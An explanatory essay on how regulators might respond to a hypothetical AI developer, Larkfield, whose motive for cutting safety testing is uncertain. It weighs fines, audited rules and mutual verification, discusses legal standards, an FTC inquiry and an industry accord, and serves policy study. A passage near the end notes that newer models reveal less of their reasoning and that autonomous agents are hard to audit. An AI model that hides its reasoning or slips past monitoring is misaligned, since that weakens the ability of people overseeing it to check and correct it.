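In the earlier example, an observer saw Larkfield skip a system card and later return to eight weeks of testing. The observer then put the probability of indifference at 0.31, competitive pressure at 0.52 and perceived threat at 0.17. Suppose a government with these beliefs can choose only one of three responses. It can fine Larkfield for skimping on tests, require eight weeks of testing from every developer, checked by outside auditors, or arrange for Larkfield and its rivals to verify each other's compliance with an agreed limit. The table gives an invented safety benefit for each response, on a scale from 0 to 10.

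| Response | Indifference (0.31) | Competitive pressure (0.52) | Perceived threat (0.17) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines alone | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Common audited rule | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Verification between rivals | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.0 |

To get a response's expected benefit, the government multiplies its benefit under each motive by the probability of that motive and adds the results. For the common rule, that is 0.31 × 6 + 0.52 × 7 + 0.17 × 4, or about 6.2. Fines work well against indifference, but a developer under competitive pressure may pay them to keep competing. The common rule removes most of the disadvantage of being careful. It helps less under perceived threat because the feared rival may be in another country. Verification addresses that fear directly, but it doesn't address an indifferent developer's reason for taking risks.

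The common rule is the best response to only one of the three motives, but it ranks first overall because it does fairly well under all of them. Its worst result is 4, compared with 1 for fines and 0 for verification, so a government that distrusted the probabilities altogether might still choose it.

Fines become a better choice than the common rule only if the probability of indifference is well above 0.31. The threshold is 0.60 if all the remaining probability goes to perceived threat, and about 0.71 if it all goes to competitive pressure. On these figures, a critic who is 50% sure that Larkfield doesn't care should still prefer the common rule to fines. With indifference held at 0.31, verification becomes the best choice once the probability of perceived threat passes 0.54.

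The table also shows how much knowing the motive is worth. A government that knew it for certain would use fines against indifference, the common rule against pressure and verification against threat, for an expected benefit of about 7.5. That is 1.3 more than the common rule achieves when the motive is unknown. If the government doesn't know the motive and chooses fines or verification, the expected benefit is at least 2.2 lower than under the common rule. On these numbers, a government loses more by choosing a poor measure than by not knowing Larkfield's motive.

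Different benefit figures can change the ranking. If the auditors are weak, an indifferent developer can evade the rule, and one under pressure will suspect its rivals of doing so. Lowering the rule's benefit from 6 to 2 under indifference and from 7 to 5 under pressure reduces its expected benefit to 3.9, which leaves the three responses almost level. The rule also loses its lead if it costs 2.2 more than verification in the same units. Fines large enough to outweigh the rewards of winning could match the rule, but their benefit under pressure would have to rise from 2 to about 6.8, close to the rule's 7.

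Adding the two omitted explanations keeps the common rule in first place but moves fines ahead of verification. With five explanations, the probabilities in the earlier example were 0.24 for indifference, 0.40 for pressure, 0.13 for threat, 0.08 for low risk belief and 0.15 for disorganisation. Suppose the common rule has a benefit of 6 under each of the last two, because it makes a developer who doubts the risk run the tests and gives a disorganised one a fixed procedure. Suppose also that fines have a benefit of 1 under low risk belief and 3 under disorganisation, and verification has 1 and 0. The expected benefits are then 6.1 for the rule, 3.4 for fines and 3.1 for verification.

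The government can also revise its choice as Larkfield responds. Suppose it asks every developer to restore eight weeks of testing, and expects refusal from 80% of indifferent developers, 20% of those under pressure and 50% of those acting from perceived threat. If Larkfield refuses, the probability of indifference rises from 0.31 to 0.57, which is still too low to favour fines alone. A second refusal, if it didn't have the same cause as the first, would raise it to 0.76, which is high enough. In practice the government would probably keep the rule and enforce it with escalating fines.

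### What the law has to prove

Legal rules differ in how much an authority must know about a developer's state of mind. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, negligence is enough for a fine. When the European Commission sets the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, none of which depends directly on motive.

American law more often requires knowledge or recklessness, and it is hard to say what a company knows when different employees know different things. Courts usually treat what employees do and know in the course of their jobs as the company's own actions and knowledge, provided the employees were acting at least partly for its benefit. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Under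 that approach, if a tester knows about a fault and a manager elsewhere knows the launch date, Larkfield would be treated as knowing both.

Other courts have been less willing to do this. In United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), which concerned false claims for government money, an appeals court refused to let a jury assemble a guilty state of mind from pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees. Criminal recklessness usually requires that somebody was aware of the risk, so a developer whose departments don't talk to each other may be harder to convict than one whose testers write frank memos to the chief executive. A duty to test reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, since a company that has to run a test can't excuse itself by saying that it never looked.

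Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to blasting and some other abnormally dangerous activities, but whether they would apply it to advanced AI is unsettled. Strict liability would make an indifferent Larkfield take account of harm to strangers, but only up to the amount it could pay. If Larkfield is worth $50 billion and causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 5% of that. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the worst outcomes, which is another argument for requiring safeguards beforehand.

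Disclosure and audit duties under state laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, mostly depend on what a developer did. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Officials can check whether a developer met these deadlines without knowing its motive. State of mind matters when a developer publishes something false, because California makes an exception for good faith.

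### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened the inquiry that summer. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that by 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company.

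The FTC can win a case without proving a bad motive. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes the FTC's inquiry as focused on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour by their models. Fear of a rival might explain why a company failed to take a precaution, but it would not make that failure reasonable.

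FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from cybersecurity tests in which they instructed the agents. According to Infobae, he also said records showed that the systems had followed their instructions and had not acted on their own. If he is right, investigators will want to know who wrote the instructions and what that person expected. Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was blunter about models that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

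Investigators could still learn a good deal about motive from the documents, as people did from the emails in Musk v. Altman. But the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case. Ferguson also leads the task force's committee on law enforcement, and the president he serves has resisted calls to slow AI development. If the FTC settles quickly or brings no case, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evidence or politics was the reason.

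### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The Accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

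At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These dates are an improvement on a general promise to be careful because an observer can record and check them.

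The Accord resembles the common audited rule with weak auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If each developer picks its own auditor, strict auditors may lose clients to lenient ones, as strict garages lost customers in the study of vehicle emissions tests. An indifferent company can sign, hire a lenient auditor and leave when it likes. A company under competitive pressure benefits more, because its main American rivals have made the same promises, but it still can't be sure they are keeping them. A company that fears a Chinese developer gains almost nothing, because no Chinese developer has signed.

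Officials may yet make parts of it compulsory. The task force has 120 days to produce its recommendations, so they should arrive in February 2027. Clayton has said it is considering mandatory incident reports. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They may then be able to obtain the logs that Representative Casar could only request in September.

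### Measures that work under several motives

Three measures seem useful whichever explanation is right, though each is stronger against some than others.

| Measure | If the developer is indifferent | If it is under competitive pressure | If it feels threatened by a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | They make lapses harder to hide | They can confirm that rivals are being careful too | They reassure it if the feared rival also admits them | The developer controls their access |
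| Common testing rules | They work if penalties are large | They reduce the cost of being careful | They help if they bind the feared rival | Developers may do only what the rules require |
| Protected reporting by staff | It exposes what leaders conceal | It strengthens staff who want more time | It does little if the staff share the fear | Each employee sees only part of the company |

External evaluators working inside a company can see internal use, abandoned tests and the dates of decisions, which people without that access mostly can't. They also help with disorganisation, because someone from outside may notice that two departments are working to incompatible schedules. Their value depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who can see everything but publish nothing may improve the company's conduct without reassuring its rivals.

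Shared rules help most when the motive is competitive pressure, but rules written for this year's models may not cover the dangers of next year's. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest a compromise they call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes breaches that the company fails to deal with. California partly does this by requiring developers to publish a safety framework, but a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it.

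Staff often know which precautions their company has refused, and they can tell a regulator if reporting is safe. Braithwaite saw safety directors in coal mines take inspectors aside to say that head office thought a repair was too expensive but would pay for it if the inspector insisted. Those directors needed a regulator they could talk to, but also one that could punish, since otherwise their information would have changed nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that inspectors who arrive looking for culprits learn less than those who seem friendly, so a purely punitive agency may cut off its best source of information. At an AI developer, such reports could help distinguish careless executives from those who have not heard what their testers found.

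The measures also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes about a fifth of the computing power used to run them, and developers would also have to deal with auditors, reports and delays. If the danger is small, as some developers sincerely believe, the public may wait longer for useful products and get little in return. Even if the danger is large, letting evaluators read a company's research plans creates another way for its secrets to leak. Monitoring may also become less effective. Mills reports that the output of newer models shows less about how they reach their answers, and that companies deploy thousands of partly autonomous agents, which would be extremely difficult to audit as they work.

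Capture is another danger, because regulators who cooperate with the same companies for years may come to see problems as the companies do. Evaluators can be even closer to developers, because they need the developers' permission to work. Mills describes distrust of some evaluators over their ties to the industry and a shared pool of investors and funders. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry includes METR, an evaluator, as well as the companies METR examined. That doesn't show that METR did anything wrong.

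Ayres and Braithwaite propose reducing capture by giving a citizens' group a formal part in the process, so that a third party watches both the regulator and the company. An independent body could also assign AI developers' auditors and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to. A developer could not then dismiss an auditor for being strict. Auditors might still hope for a later job with the developer, so the rules would also need to restrict such hiring.

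The rules could also favour large companies, as critics of Amodei's proposals complained. An annual audit costing $20 million is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have called for tighter rules, could easily afford to comply. California limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a start-up with a powerful model and few customers could escape those duties. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer, although someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

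### Where motive still matters

None of these measures requires judging the developer's character, but some other decisions do, such as how much to blame the people involved. Executives who hid a known fault to protect their bonuses deserve a different judgment from executives who released a system they knew was faulty because they mistakenly believed a dangerous rival was days from winning. The families of anyone who was hurt have a reasonable interest in knowing the motive, even if the remedy is the same.

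Penalties often depend on motive too. American juries can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct, and judges commonly consider motive in sentencing. A regulator should therefore demand better evidence for a heavy personal penalty than for a new testing rule. A 0.31 probability that a company is indifferent is high enough to justify designing a rule that such a company can't easily evade, but far too low to justify ruining an executive's career.

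Motive matters most when a regulator or a rival has to rely on the developer's word. Suppose Larkfield promises not to use a new model internally until its tests are finished. If it normally cuts corners only when rivals are close, the promise is more reliable while its lead is comfortable than after that lead shrinks. If it is indifferent to safety, it will keep the promise only as long as breaking it seems risky. If it is disorganised, its leaders may be sincere, but an engineer who never heard about the promise may start using the model anyway. An evaluator with access to Larkfield's usage logs could check whether it kept the promise without having to guess which kind of company it is.
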